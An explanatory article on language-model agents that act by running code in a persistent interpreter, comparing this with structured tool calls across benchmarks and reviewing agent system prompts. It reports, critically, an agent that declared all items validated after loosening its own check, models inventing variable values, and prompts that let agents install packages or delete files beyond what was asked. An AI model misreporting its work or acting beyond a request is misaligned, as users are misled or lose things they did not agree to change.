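# Language-model agents that act by running code in a persistent interpreter: design patterns and failure modes

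## How a code-acting agent works

A code-acting agent is a language-model agent whose actions are blocks of executable code. The model writes a short program, an interpreter runs it, and the model receives the output or error before writing the next one. These programs can search the web, query a database, edit files or move a robot arm. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) named the approach CodeAct in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*. Open-source frameworks still use it, including smolagents, from the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenHands, a platform for software-development agents.

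### The parts of the system

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces more text, so it cannot look anything up or change anything on its own. An agent is a program that connects the model's output to software that can do these things. Hugging Face's *What are agents?* defines agents as "programs where LLM outputs control the workflow". A tool is a function, such as a web search, that the agent can call. Most agents use structured tool calls, in which the model writes the tool's name and arguments in a fixed format, usually JSON, and other software makes the call. In a code-acting agent, the model instead writes code, usually Python, that calls tools like any other function.

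A code block is the code that the agent submits in one turn. The interpreter is the program that runs the block. It keeps a namespace, which is a table linking names to the values, functions and modules they refer to. After the line `x = 5` runs, the table links `x` to 5.

A persistent interpreter is simple to implement. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) passes the model's code to Python's `exec` function along with two dictionaries. One holds the functions that the code can call. The other starts empty, and Python fills it with the variables and functions that the code defines. If the harness keeps the second dictionary, the next block of code can use them. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for small models, writes this step as S′ = exec(c, N, S), where running code c with the permitted built-in functions N updates the stored variables from S to S′. *CaveAgent* (Ran, Wan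 and colleagues, 2026) also stores tools, such as a search tool, in the same namespace as the variables.

The harness is the software around the model and the interpreter. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (May, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as parsing the model's reply, calling the interpreter and the tools, formatting the result and enforcing limits such as a maximum number of turns. The harness sends the result back to the model as an observation, which can be printed output, a returned value or an error. A turn is one model call and the execution of the code block it produced, if any.

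### One cycle, step by step

Before the first turn, the harness stores the user's request and the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Hugging Face's *smolagents documentation* describes the cycle that follows. The harness turns its log of everything so far into a list of messages and sends them to the model. The model replies, typically with a few sentences of reasoning followed by a code block between agreed markers (a pair of "execute" tags in the original CodeAct prompt). The harness extracts the code, runs it and adds the result to the log, and then the next cycle begins.

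The reasoning and the code have different effects. *ReAct* (Yao et al., 2022), an influential early account of such loops, describes an agent as a policy π(aₜ | cₜ). The policy selects an action aₜ given the context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), the sequence of observations and actions so far. A written thought lengthens the context and so influences later choices, but the agent has to run code to change anything outside the context or get an observation back.

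Harnesses differ in what they return to the model. In smolagents, the observation is the printed text plus the block's return value, as Imankulov explains in *The smolagents version* (2026). If the code fails, the model instead reads Python's traceback, which names the error and the line where it occurred. The robot agent in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) also receives any images its code displays, followed by the control steps and time it has left.

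Frameworks also differ in how the agent's loop ends. According to OpenHands' *Main Agent and Capabilities*, the agent chooses at each turn between talking to the user and running code, so a plain reply returns control to the user. A smolagents agent calls a function named `final_answer` from inside its code, and the framework then stops the loop.

A small example shows the whole cycle. Suppose a user gives an agent a file, `sales.csv`, says that its columns are region, units and revenue, and asks which region earned the most per unit sold. The file holds this table:

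| region | units | revenue |
|---|---|---|
| North | 120 | 2,400 |
| South | 80 | 2,000 |
| East | 50 | 900 |

On the first turn the model reasons that it should read the file and divide revenue by units. It writes:

```python
import csv
rows = list(csv.DictReader(open("sales.csv")))
per_unit = {r["region"]: int(r["revenue"]) / int(r["units"]) for r in rows}
best = max(per_unit, key=per_unit.get)
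print(best, per_unit[best])
```

The interpreter gets as far as the third line. The observation is a traceback that ends:

```
ValueError: invalid literal for int() with base 10: '2,400'
```

Python's `int` function does not accept the comma in "2,400". On the second turn the model strips the commas out. It has no need to read the file again, because the line that created `rows` ran before the error and the variable is still in the namespace:

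```python
per_unit = {r["region"]: int(r["revenue"].replace(",", "")) / int(r["units"])
            for r in rows}
best = max(per_unit, key=per_unit.get)
print(best, per_unit[best])
```

This time the observation is `South 25.0`. On the third turn the model writes no code and answers that South earned the most, at 25 per unit.

The traceback made that mistake easy to find, but plenty of wrong code runs without an error. Wang and colleagues include such a case in a worked example that they gave to models when collecting training data. The task is a puzzle about moves on a grid, with three sample queries whose correct answers are 1, 6 and −1. The first program runs without an error but prints 1, 6 and 8. The next message in the example traces the wrong answer to a missing check for destinations too far away to reach. The second program adds the check and prints the right answers. This correction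 was possible because the task included expected answers, which many real requests do not.

### Three kinds of state

By the end of the sales example, information about the task sits in three different places:

| After | Text the model can see | Names the agent has added to the namespace | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | The request, the first block, the traceback | `csv`, `rows` | `sales.csv`, unchanged |
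| Turn 2 | All of that, the second block, `South 25.0` | `csv`, `rows`, `per_unit`, `best` | `sales.csv`, unchanged |

The whole sales table is in `rows`, but the only figures from it in the model's context are "2,400" and the final 25.0. The row for East is not there. If someone had typed 5 units in that row instead of 50, the second block would have printed `East 180.0`, and nothing in the context would have shown why.

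Ran and colleagues describe the first two kinds of state with a pair of equations:

hₜ = LLM(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Sₜ = Exec(cₜ, Sₜ₋₁)

Here hₜ is the text history after turn t (the "in-prompt context"), xₜ is the incoming request or observation, cₜ is the code the model writes, and Sₜ is the state of the interpreter (the "in-runtime context"). S does not appear on the right-hand side of the first equation, so the interpreter's contents can reach the model only through xₜ. A value can remain in memory indefinitely without reaching the model if no code block prints or returns it.

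Much of the design's appeal comes from keeping data in the interpreter, separate from the text the model reads. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a table with a million rows would not fit. If the table is stored in a variable, only the variable's name has to appear in the model's text. The agent can use that name to filter the table, join it to another table and pass it to a tool without copying out any rows.

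The drawback is that the model may write code for data it has never looked at. Imankulov describes a smolagents run in which the agent, using Claude Haiku 4.5, had to collect stories from two link-sharing sites, Hacker News and Lobsters. Its first code block downloaded both front pages into variables, `hn_html` and `lobsters_html`, without printing either. Later blocks searched the pages for elements whose names the model had guessed. The guesses for titles and links were correct, but on Lobsters the guesses for tags and discussion links matched nothing. The code printed only that it had found 6 relevant items, and the run ended with a message that all 13 items had passed validation. They passed because the agent's own definition of a valid item made the discussion link optional. Imankulov writes that the agent had no way to verify its guesses against the page. That seems too strong, since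 one line printing part of `lobsters_html`, which the agent never wrote, would have put the markup into the next observation.

A model can also make up a variable's contents instead of printing them. Wang and colleagues list this among the limitations of CodeActAgent, the model they trained to act by running code.

The third kind of state consists of files, databases, online services and physical objects, which outlast the interpreter. In experiments by May and colleagues, some agents run in an interpreter that clears its variables after every turn, but their progress on the task remains. Errors do not undo changes to this state either. A block that sends an email on its second line and fails on its fifth has still sent the email, and a corrected version run from the top will send another.

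The three kinds of state also don't update one another automatically. If the user corrects `sales.csv` after the first turn, `rows` keeps the old figures until a block reads the file again, and the text keeps what earlier blocks printed. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, describes the state of an agent's environment as often implicit and difficult to verify, especially over long tasks. Some designers respond by putting more of that state into the text. For instance, the runtime layer in *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026) adds a compact view of the current execution state to the model's input before each action, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct it from a long history.

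### Acting through code and writing code for someone else

A code-acting agent writes and runs code to achieve something else, such as finding an answer or booking a flight, and the user may never look at the code. A programming assistant, by contrast, writes code that a person asked for and will read, perhaps change, and decide whether to run. Hugging Face makes this distinction in its introduction to *smolagents*, which describes agents that write their actions in code "as opposed to 'agents being used to write code'".

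An agent can write code both for its user and to carry out its own actions. When an OpenHands agent fixes a bug, for example, it produces code for the user by running its own shell commands and Python. That second kind of code runs as soon as the model has written it. Unless the harness adds a checking step, no person reads it first, so a bad line takes effect before anyone can object.

### Where the approach came from

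Several research groups ran model-written code in an interpreter in 2022. In September, Liang and colleagues used it to control robots, with loops that checked a camera while the robot moved. In November, *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues) had a model write programs to do arithmetic, noting that a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting 50 in a row right. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) used the same method and solved about 61% of school mathematics problems with large numbers substituted in, against little more than 20% for the same model reasoning in words. It ran each program once, at the end, but noted that one could run a program piece by piece and feed the results back to the model. In *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), a model played the video game Minecraft by writing programs, and received any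 errors so that it could try again. After a message that no item called "acacia axe" existed, it rewrote its program to make a wooden axe. In November 2023, *TaskWeaver* (Qiao, Li and colleagues at Microsoft) turned a user's requests into Python and kept the variables for the whole conversation, much as a Jupyter notebook keeps them from one cell to the next. CodeAct, published in February 2024, criticized most earlier systems for committing to a complete program in advance, and noted that even Voyager had to write and run a whole function before it could react to anything. A CodeAct agent can run a single line and look at the result before deciding what to do next. The paper proposed this as a general way for agents to act, in place of structured tool calls, and compared the two approaches on 17 models.

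## Code compared with structured tool calls

A code block can make a single tool call, just as JSON can. It can also repeat the call in a loop, make it only when a condition is met, pass one tool's result directly to another, and process data without showing it to the model. This usually saves turns and tokens. How much it improves an agent's answers depends on the task, the model and the software the code can reach.

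### Fifteen lookups, three ways

Suppose a user asks which of five countries has the warmest capital right now. The agent has three tools. `capital` returns a country's capital, `coordinates` returns a city's latitude and longitude, and `temperature` returns the current temperature at those coordinates. Each lookup needs the result of the one before it, so each country takes three calls and the whole task takes fifteen.

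An agent that can make only one structured call per turn needs fifteen turns to gather the data. Many models can put several independent calls in one reply, which reduces the work to three rounds: five capitals, then five pairs of coordinates, then five temperatures. Three is the minimum, because the model has to read each round's results and copy them into the next round's calls. A code-acting agent can do it all in one block:

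```python
temps = {}
for country in ["Costa Rica", "Ghana", "Japan", "Norway", "Peru"]:
    city = capital(country)
    lat, lon = coordinates(city)
    temps[city] = temperature(lat, lon)
warmest = max(temps, key=temps.get)
print(warmest, temps[warmest])
```

The cities and coordinates stay in variables, and the observation is a single line. The same loop would work for a hundred countries with a longer list. If a weather station were offline, an `if` statement in the block could try the next nearest one, whereas an agent making structured calls would have to read the failed result and try the next station in another round.

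As in the sales example, the model also sees less when it uses code. If `coordinates` returned San Jose, California, instead of San José, the capital of Costa Rica, a model making structured calls would see a latitude of 37 degrees and might notice that it is much too far north. The block above prints only the winner. Printing all of `temps` would use a few more tokens and show a suspicious temperature, but not the wrong coordinates behind it.

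### CodeAct's two experiments

Wang and colleagues expected code to work better for two main reasons. Models see far more code in training than JSON tool calls, so they should make fewer mistakes when writing it. Code can also combine calls, as in the example above. The CodeAct paper tested each idea in a separate experiment on 17 models.

The test of familiarity used tasks from API-Bank, an existing collection of tool-use tasks, and included only those that a single call could complete. Each model wrote the call as a Python function call, a JSON object or text in a fixed format, and the researchers checked whether running it gave the correct output. Because there were no calls to combine, code could have an advantage only if models were more familiar with it. For most models, code did as well as the other formats or better. Open-source models consistently did worst with JSON, but commercial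 models handled it reasonably well. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commercial models had been trained to write it.

For the second experiment the researchers wrote a new benchmark, M3ToolEval. Its 82 tasks cover five areas, including web browsing, finance and travel planning, and typically require several calls to several tools. A model had ten turns. In each turn it could either act or propose an answer, which had to match the correct one exactly. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average number of turns per task for four of the models:

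| Model | Code | Text | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106 preview) | 74.4% in 5.5 turns | 53.7% in 7.7 turns | 52.4% in 7.6 turns |
| Claude 2 | 54.9% in 7.2 turns | 29.3% in 8.5 turns | 39.0% in 8.3 turns |
| Claude Instant 1 | 20.7% in 8.8 turns | 24.4% in 8.9 turns | 31.7% in 8.6 turns |
| Lemur 70B | 13.4% in 9.1 turns | 12.2% in 9.4 turns | 15.9% in 9.3 turns |

Wang and colleagues count code as the best format for 12 of the 17 models. Two of those 12 are three-way ties, including one where all three formats scored zero, so code alone was best for ten. The large gains were among the more capable commercial models. Lemur, the open-source model with the highest code score, did slightly better with JSON.

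There are only 82 tasks, so each is worth 1.2 percentage points. With GPT-4, code beat text by 17 tasks. Treating the two sets of runs as independent samples gives a 95% interval of about 6 to 35 points, so the advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Claude Instant did better with JSON by nine tasks, which could be chance.

The comparison's design matters more than its sample size because the JSON and text agents could call only one tool at a time. The question about capitals takes fifteen turns this way, so an agent would fail it at the ten-turn limit however well it chose its calls. With parallel calls, it would have finished in four turns, including the answer. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from the restriction rather than the format.

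The turn counts also partly reflect the success rates. A correct answer ended the run, while a wrong one left the model free to continue, so most failures probably ran to the ten-turn limit. If every failed run took all ten turns, GPT-4's successful runs averaged about 4 turns with code, 5.4 with JSON and 5.7 with text. Code would still have used fewer turns, but by a smaller margin than the published averages suggest. A model that finished its calls early also had more turns left to try another answer.

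### Code execution with MCP, Code Mode and programmatic tool calling

Interest in the approach grew again in 2025, mainly because agents had so many tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic launched in November 2024, lets an agent connect to any server that offers tools in its format. Most agents load the definition of every connected tool into the model's context before processing the user's request, and every tool result also passes through the context.

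In September 2025 the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare proposed a different way to use the same servers. In *Code Mode*, Varda and Pai describe software that converts MCP tools into TypeScript functions. The model gets a single tool, which runs code, and it reads only what the code logs. Varda and Pai argue, as CodeAct does, that models are more familiar with code than with tool calls, because their training data includes millions of real software projects but mostly artificial examples of tool calls.

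Anthropic published a similar design, code execution with MCP, two months later. It presents each tool as a file, so the agent can list the files and open only the ones it needs. One of its examples is a request to copy a meeting transcript from Google Drive into Salesforce, a customer database. With structured calls, the model reads the whole transcript as a result and then rewrites it as an argument, which could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. In code, the transcript is a variable that one function returns and the other takes as input. Sensitive data can also move between services without entering the model's context, as long as the code doesn't print it.

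The best-known figure from this work, a cut from 150,000 tokens to 2,000 (98.7%), describes one illustrative task. The saving comes from reading a few tool definitions instead of all of them. A search tool that shows the model only the relevant definitions also shortens the context, without requiring the agent to act through code. Carey acknowledges this in *Code Mode*, a later Cloudflare post with the same main title, and gives an example with a larger saving. Cloudflare's programming interface has over 2,500 endpoints, or separate operations, and defining each as an ordinary tool would take 1.17 million tokens. The company's server instead offers two tools, which together take about 1,000 tokens. The agent writes code to search the interface's specification with one tool and to call the operations it has found with the other. According to Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals*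 (2026), the technique is on by default in the company's portals, which combine several MCP servers.

Anthropic also offers the pattern as a built-in feature of its Claude models and explains it in *Programmatic tool calling*. The developer marks the tools that code may call, and Claude writes Python that calls them as functions. When the code reaches one of these functions, it pauses while the developer's software carries out the call and returns the result. The code then continues, and Claude reads only the final output.

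According to Anthropic's documentation, adding this feature to basic search tools improved results on BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA, two tests of multistep research, by an average of 11% while using 24% fewer input tokens. Code suits this kind of research because the agent can filter the large amount of text a search returns before the model reads any of it. On an internal project-management benchmark with 75 tools, the feature cut billed input tokens by about 38% and left accuracy unchanged. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks where each turn involves one or two calls in sequence, scores stayed the same and costs rose by about 8%. Anthropic was measuring its own product, though reporting an unfavorable result makes the figures more useful.

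### Independent comparisons in 2026

*E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compares code with structured calls that can run in parallel, a comparison missing from CodeAct. Its 323 tasks involve changing data in simulated versions of a game, a music service and a meeting application. An attempt succeeds only if the final database is exactly right. Eleven models tried each task three times with ordinary tools, and three times with the option of writing code that calls those tools. All eleven did better when they could write code, and the average success rate rose from 54.6% to 63.9%.

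With code, the average number of tool calls per task fell from 60.4 to 15.9, counting a whole code block as one call. The number of turns fell by a third, from 14.9 to 9.9, even though the models without code were already grouping their calls, at about four per turn.

The gains were largest on tasks that required filtering by several conditions (10.6 points) or retrieving all the relevant records (10.1 points). They were smallest on tasks that depended on an exact threshold or boundary (7.6 points). On the easy tasks, where a model never chose to write code, having the option made almost no difference. However, the benchmark favours code. A model with access to code and database queries devised the tasks, and the researchers deliberately withheld those abilities from the agents in the basic version. They also removed tasks that a weak model could solve easily. A sample of everyday requests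 would probably show a smaller gain.

A model must also know the format of a tool's result before it writes code that uses the result. In the example about capitals, the line `lat, lon = coordinates(city)` assumes that the tool returns a pair of numbers. If it returned a dictionary with the keys "lat" and "lon", Python would assign the keys to the variables instead of the numbers, without raising an error on that line. A model making structured calls would not need to know the format in advance, because it could read the dictionary and copy out the numbers.

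Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, measured how much it matters to describe what each function returns. Three open-weight models attempted 119 tasks in a simulated workplace with 42 tools. In the code condition, they received each function's signature with either a description of what it returns or a note that it returns a dictionary or a list.

| Model | Structured calls | Code, results described | Code, results not described |
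|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

With descriptions, all three models scored higher with code, although Gemma's gain is small enough to be due to chance. Without them, Gemma and Nemotron did much worse with code than with structured calls. Rai wrote the descriptions by hand and allowed only three code executions per task, which gave the agents little chance to print a sample result and inspect it first. With a higher limit, the lack of descriptions might have lowered scores less. The finding still fits the smolagents run that Imankulov described, in which an agent guessed the structure of a web page and lost the links it was looking for. Anthropic also advises developers in its documentation to describe the format of each tool's output in detail.

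Rai's results also show that shorter tool lists explain only part of the token savings from code. With structured calls and all 42 tool definitions, Qwen used about 26,600 tokens per task. Having a small model select the relevant tools in advance reduced this to 15,100, while letting Qwen search for tools and call them from code reduced it to 4,400. The difference grew with the number of tools. In a small trial of ten tasks with 200 tools, structured calls took about 148,000 tokens per task and code took 7,800. With 2,000 tools, the definitions no longer fit in Qwen's context, but the code version solved nine of the ten tasks.

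CodeAct's argument that models do better with code because they are more familiar with it has held up less well. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats across 14 models on 309 entries from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of whether models call the right functions with the right arguments. Code matched or beat JSON for 11 models, and two versions of GPT-5.6 gained 10.6 points. But the average across all 14 was 78.6% for JSON and 77.0% for code, because GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini scored 20 to 27 points lower with code. Those three wrote the characters `\n` where their scripts needed actual line breaks, so Python rejected the scripts.

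A code-acting agent would normally see that error and could try again. Patel and colleagues stopped each run after one script, so their test measures how well a model writes code at the first attempt. It also doesn't measure how well code passes results between tools, because the simulated tools return only their own arguments. In one task, a model had to find a circle's circumference and use it as the side of a square. The circumference tool returned the radius, so the model's script calculated the circumference itself. In the results for chains of calls, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.5% with JSON to 73.1% with code, although Patel and colleagues write that all five Anthropic models did at least as well with code as with JSON in every additional test.

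The same study gives clearer evidence on large batches. Claude Sonnet 5, when asked to make many independent calls at once, produced complete sets of JSON calls for up to 70 items. Its success rate fell to 75% at 72 items and to zero at 100. With code, the model still made every call at 100 items, since a loop is no harder to write for 100 items than for ten. GPT-5.6-Sol still produced complete sets of JSON calls at 100 items, so the limit depends on the model and is not inherent to JSON calls.

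Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, found that on longer office tasks, what the code could access mattered more than the format of the agents' actions. The tasks came from TheAgentCompany, which simulates work at a software company, and APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law. The agents made structured calls, wrote Python that could act only through the same tools, or wrote commands for Bash, a Unix shell that could run any program installed on the machine.

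| Benchmark and model | Structured calls | Python limited to the same tools | Bash only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | 44.9% | 52.9% | 69.4% |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 45.1% | 67.1% |
| APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | 41.1% | 40.1% | 48.5% |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 39.8% | 37.8% | 44.6% |

The restricted Python used between 15% and 57% fewer tokens than structured calls, but it raised the score in only one of the four cases. Bash raised it in all four. Both have loops and variables, so those features cannot explain the difference between them. Wang and colleagues had also listed access to existing software as an advantage of code, and these results support that advantage more strongly than the ability to combine calls. However, TheAgentCompany has no tool catalog, so Mak and colleagues wrote 60 tools for it, and a better set might have narrowed the gap. On APEX-Agents,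 which supplies its own tools, Bash's lead over structured calls was smaller, at 5 to 7 points. Bash's extra freedom also makes it more important to isolate the code.

### When structured calls are the better choice

Code adds a fixed overhead, since the model has to write a program and the harness has to run it somewhere. If the agent has few tools and they return short results, code may save little. In the tests of parallel calls by Patel and colleagues, code used more tokens than JSON until a task required about 26 calls, mainly because its instructions were longer. The τ²-bench result is another example of this overhead.

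Code also saves little when the model has to read the data itself. Suppose an agent must judge whether a customer's letter is a complaint or a question. It can fetch the letter with code or a structured tool call, but the code has to print the full text for the model to read. If the next step depends on the model's judgment, the program has to stop after printing it. Anthropic lists such sequences as a weak fit for programmatic tool calling, along with tools that need a response from the user between calls.

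*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared code with structured calls by running three GPT-4-generation models on tasks with real MCP servers. Code used fewer tokens and turns, with similar quality overall. Structured calls sometimes did better on open-ended work with text from Wikipedia or Reddit, where the agent could adjust its search as it read. Code also did worse on some tasks that involved three servers, typically because the program left out a condition that an agent working step by step could have discovered. There were only four such tasks, and the agent was supposed to put the entire workflow into one program. An agent can instead write shorter blocks of code and check the output between them, but it then saves fewer turns.

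Some actions are also simpler with a dedicated tool. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) replaced all the tools of two programming agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with a single one that ran code in a persistent interpreter. Success rates barely changed on either 93 computing tasks or 100 repairs to real software projects. Codex's costs on the repairs were 20% lower than with its usual tools. On the computing tasks, Claude's costs were 25% lower than with the cheapest alternative, a reduced set of Bash and tools for reading and searching files. On the repairs, however, Claude wrote 40% more output tokens because it had to write a script for every file edit instead of using its editing tool. Its costs there rose by 14%, though this could be chance.

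An agent can have both options, as in the E-Bench experiment, where models mostly reserved code for the demanding tasks. For developers who are unsure, Anthropic recommends measuring billed tokens with and without programmatic calling on a sample of their own requests. The result can also depend on the harness. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compares MCP tools with command-line tools on one software task in five harnesses. The MCP version used 43% fewer input tokens in Claude Code and 16 times as many in Codex, but each side had only two to four completed runs, too few to separate the effect of the interface from ordinary variation between runs.

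## What the system prompt tells the agent

The system prompt for a code-acting agent covers practical details, such as how to mark code so that the harness can extract it, which tools exist, and whether variables persist between turns. Most of its other instructions guard against particular mistakes.

### CodeAct's prompt

Wang and colleagues published the system prompt from a deployed version of CodeAct. It has about 150 words and no worked tasks, which makes it a "zero-shot" prompt. It describes the interpreter as a Jupyter notebook, gives the markers for code, and instructs the model to attempt fewer things at a time rather than put too much code in one block. Small blocks limit how far a mistake can spread. If a single block reads a price list, calculates a quote and emails it to a customer, the customer can receive a wrong quote because the model guessed which column holds the price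 before seeing any of the data.

The model should also import packages and define variables before using them, because Python raises a `NameError` for undefined names. If a package is missing, the model can install it with pip without asking the user.

The prompt tells the model to stop running code and reply once an execution result contains the answer, which avoids wasting turns. It also tells the model to run code for the user whenever possible, because a model used to answering programming questions might otherwise reply with a script and leave the user to run it. The prompt makes no exception for code with lasting effects, so the model might delete a user's duplicate photos when the user only asked how to delete them.

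Wang and colleagues used a different, deliberately simple prompt for their M3ToolEval benchmark. It contained little more than the tools, the formats for calls and answers, and a reminder to print the final answer. The success rates on that benchmark are therefore not evidence that the advice about small blocks or stopping works.

### The ten rules in smolagents

Hugging Face's *Building good agents* reprints the much longer prompt of `CodeAgent`, the code-acting agent in smolagents. It contains six worked examples, a list of tools and ten numbered rules:

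| Rule | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|
| 1. Write a thought, then code between the agreed markers | The harness cannot find the code |
| 2. Use only variables that you have defined | The block stops with a `NameError` |
| 3. Pass arguments to tools directly, not inside a dictionary | The tool receives a dictionary in place of its first argument |
| 4. Don't chain too many calls in one block, especially if the output format is unpredictable | A later call receives input it cannot use |
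| 5. Call tools only when needed, and never repeat an identical call | The agent pays twice for the same result |
| 6. Don't give a variable the name of a tool | The variable hides the tool |
| 7. Create no "notional" variables | The agent mistakes a made-up value for a real one |
| 8. Import only from the listed modules | The interpreter refuses the import |
| 9. Variables and imports persist | The agent repeats work it has already done |
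| 10. Don't give up, and solve the task instead of giving directions | The agent stops early or leaves the work to the user |

One of the prompt's examples shows why rule 4 matters. An agent has to find out whether Guangzhou or Shanghai has more people, so it searches for each city in a loop and prints the results. The search for Guangzhou returns a list containing one sentence, but the search for Shanghai returns plain text, "26 million (2019)". If the same block had taken the first item of each result, it would have got the whole sentence for Guangzhou but only the character "2" for Shanghai, and Python would not have raised an error. Because the agent prints the results before using them, it can read both figures and answer correctly.

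The rule allows the agent to chain tool calls in one block when the output format is known. In another example, one block translates a French question and passes the translation directly to a tool that answers questions about images, which is safe because a translation is always text.

The Guangzhou example also has a syntax error. Its `print` call lacks a closing parenthesis, so Python would reject the block before running any search. A model that copied the line exactly would get the same error.

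Rules 2 and 7 cover two ways of handling a missing value. Suppose the agent in the sales example needs an exchange rate it hasn't looked up. If it writes `revenue * rate`, Python raises a `NameError`, and the traceback shows what is missing. If it first writes `rate = 1.1` as a stand-in, the code complies with rule 2 and runs. This can do more harm than leaving the value missing, because every later figure depends on an invented number and no error reveals it.

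Rule 6 gives `final_answer` as an example of a variable name to avoid. An agent that stores its result under that name hides the function it must call to finish.

Rule 5 is too strict if the model follows it literally. A search that timed out may succeed on the second attempt. If the user corrects `sales.csv` during a task, the agent has to repeat the same call to read the new figures.

### Differences between the documentation and the repository

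The documentation's version of the prompt, reprinted in *Building good agents*, starts each block with the word "Code:" and finishes it with an end-of-code marker. In the smolagents repository, Villanova del Moral's *Change code tags to xml* replaced these with a pair of "code" tags, rewriting rule 1 of the template and leaving the other nine rules unchanged. The documentation's version ends with a line promising the model $1,000,000 for a correct solution, which the repository's template lacks. Both versions are missing the same parenthesis.

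A developer who copies the older prompt could end up with a model that marks its code one way and a harness that looks for different markers. According to Hugging Face's *Agents*, the smolagents 1.26.0 reference page, developers can choose the markers themselves.

Villanova del Moral's change also let developers add their own instructions to the prompt. Hugging Face had advised against editing the prompt right away, because it contains many adjustments that a developer could easily break. Guidance about a single tool belongs in that tool's description.

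The framework also has a structured-output mode, in which the model's reply must fit a fixed format. The template for this mode has no rule about code markers, and its list of rules starts with the one about defined variables. According to Hugging Face's reference page, the mode improves performance for many models, but the page gives no figures.

### Prompts for persistent and stateless runtimes

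KodeAgent, another agent framework, has a stateless runtime, so its prompt states the opposite of smolagents' rule 9. The prompt warns in five places that each code block runs on its own. One warning is an example in which the first block sets `x = 5` and the second fails when it tries to print `x`. The model must print anything it will need later and import modules again in every block.

These warnings address a common problem. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes a research agent that made 1,213 errors in a stateless runtime and 91 in a persistent one. Most of the stateless errors came from undefined variables and conflicting definitions.

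Without persistent variables, the agent needs another way to carry data forward. In one of KodeAgent's examples, a search returns a list of links, and the model copies the first link from the observation into its next block. A smolagents agent, whose variables persist, could have written `results[0]`. Copying works for a link but not for a large table, and the model can make a mistake each time it copies. In another example, the first block downloads a table to a file and prints the file's location, and the second opens the file and counts the rows.

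KodeAgent's prompt also forbids code and a final answer in the same reply, so an agent that runs code sees the result before answering. The smolagents prompt does not have this restriction. In its first example, a single code block generates an image and passes it directly to `final_answer`. This saves a turn, but the run ends before the model can check the image.

Symbolica's *Agent* gives the prompt for an agent in a persistent REPL, an interactive session that runs each piece of code as it arrives. Symbolica asks for one concise block of code per turn, either to inspect something or to make progress on the task. The model should first examine the objects it has or try small experiments, rather than make assumptions about them. The agent in Imankulov's example skipped this step when it guessed the structure of the Lobsters page.

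In an earlier set of templates, Symbolica also told the model never to define its own functions or classes, except for immediate use in the same block. This rule gives up one benefit of a persistent namespace, the ability to reuse helper functions in later turns, but it leaves fewer old definitions for later code to call by mistake.

### Instructions that conflict

The guide that reprints rule 4 also advises developers to reduce the number of model calls as much as possible. This advice conflicts with the rule, because each time the agent stops to print a result before using it, it needs another call. In the example about capitals, an agent that stopped to check the format of each tool's output would need at least three blocks instead of one.

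Hugging Face suggests changing the tools to avoid some of these calls. Its example is an assistant for a surf-trip company that looks up the travel distance and the weather for each surf spot. A developer can combine the two lookups in one function so the agent doesn't have to chain them. Describing each tool's output, which helped in Rai's tests, also avoids calls because the agent doesn't have to print a sample to learn the format.

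The best format for a tool's output depends on whether the model or its code will use the result. Hugging Face recommends that a weather tool return a sentence with labels and units instead of a list of three numbers. A sentence is easier for the model to read, but code that needs only the temperature would have to extract it from the text.

Error messages can also mislead an agent. Hugging Face's improved weather tool is meant to explain how to format the date if Python cannot read it. But the tool's code calls Python's date parser without a required argument, so it would fail on every date and return the same message. An agent that followed the advice would keep rewriting a date that was already correct.

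Developers can also generate this guidance from an agent's failures. In *I-PTC* (2026), an updating agent receives the code, errors and tracebacks from each batch of tasks. It turns them into short usage notes or corrections, which the system adds to the tool descriptions for later agents.

The prompts also differ on what to do when a task is impossible. KodeAgent's model can give a final answer that explains the problem and marks the task as unsuccessful. The prompt's example is a request for a video of the moon when the agent has no tool for making videos. Symbolica's model should raise an `AgentError` with a detailed reason. Rule 10 in the smolagents prompt is not to give up. An agent could still report the problem through `final_answer`, but none of the ten rules suggests it. A model that takes rule 10 literally could continue until it reaches the step limit, which is 20 by default.

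Instructions within a single prompt can contradict each other. Symbolica's template for models that write code directly in their replies requires every reply to combine text with a code block, but a later line ends with "never include explanations or output except as code".

### Teaching the same habits through training

Developers can also train a model to work as they want, so the prompt needs fewer instructions and examples. Wang and colleagues did this with CodeActInstruct, a collection of 7,139 trajectories, or complete records of an agent working on a task. The tasks involved looking up facts, solving mathematics problems, writing programs, querying tables and controlling a simulated household robot.

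The researchers selected difficult tasks, then had GPT-3.5 and two Claude models attempt them. GPT-4 tried a subset that none of the others had solved. The prompts included worked examples that encouraged useful habits. In the programming example, the model tested its program on sample cases before submitting it. The household robot example used loops and `if` statements to search several places in one block of code. A model trained on the resulting trajectories could learn these habits without the examples in its prompt.

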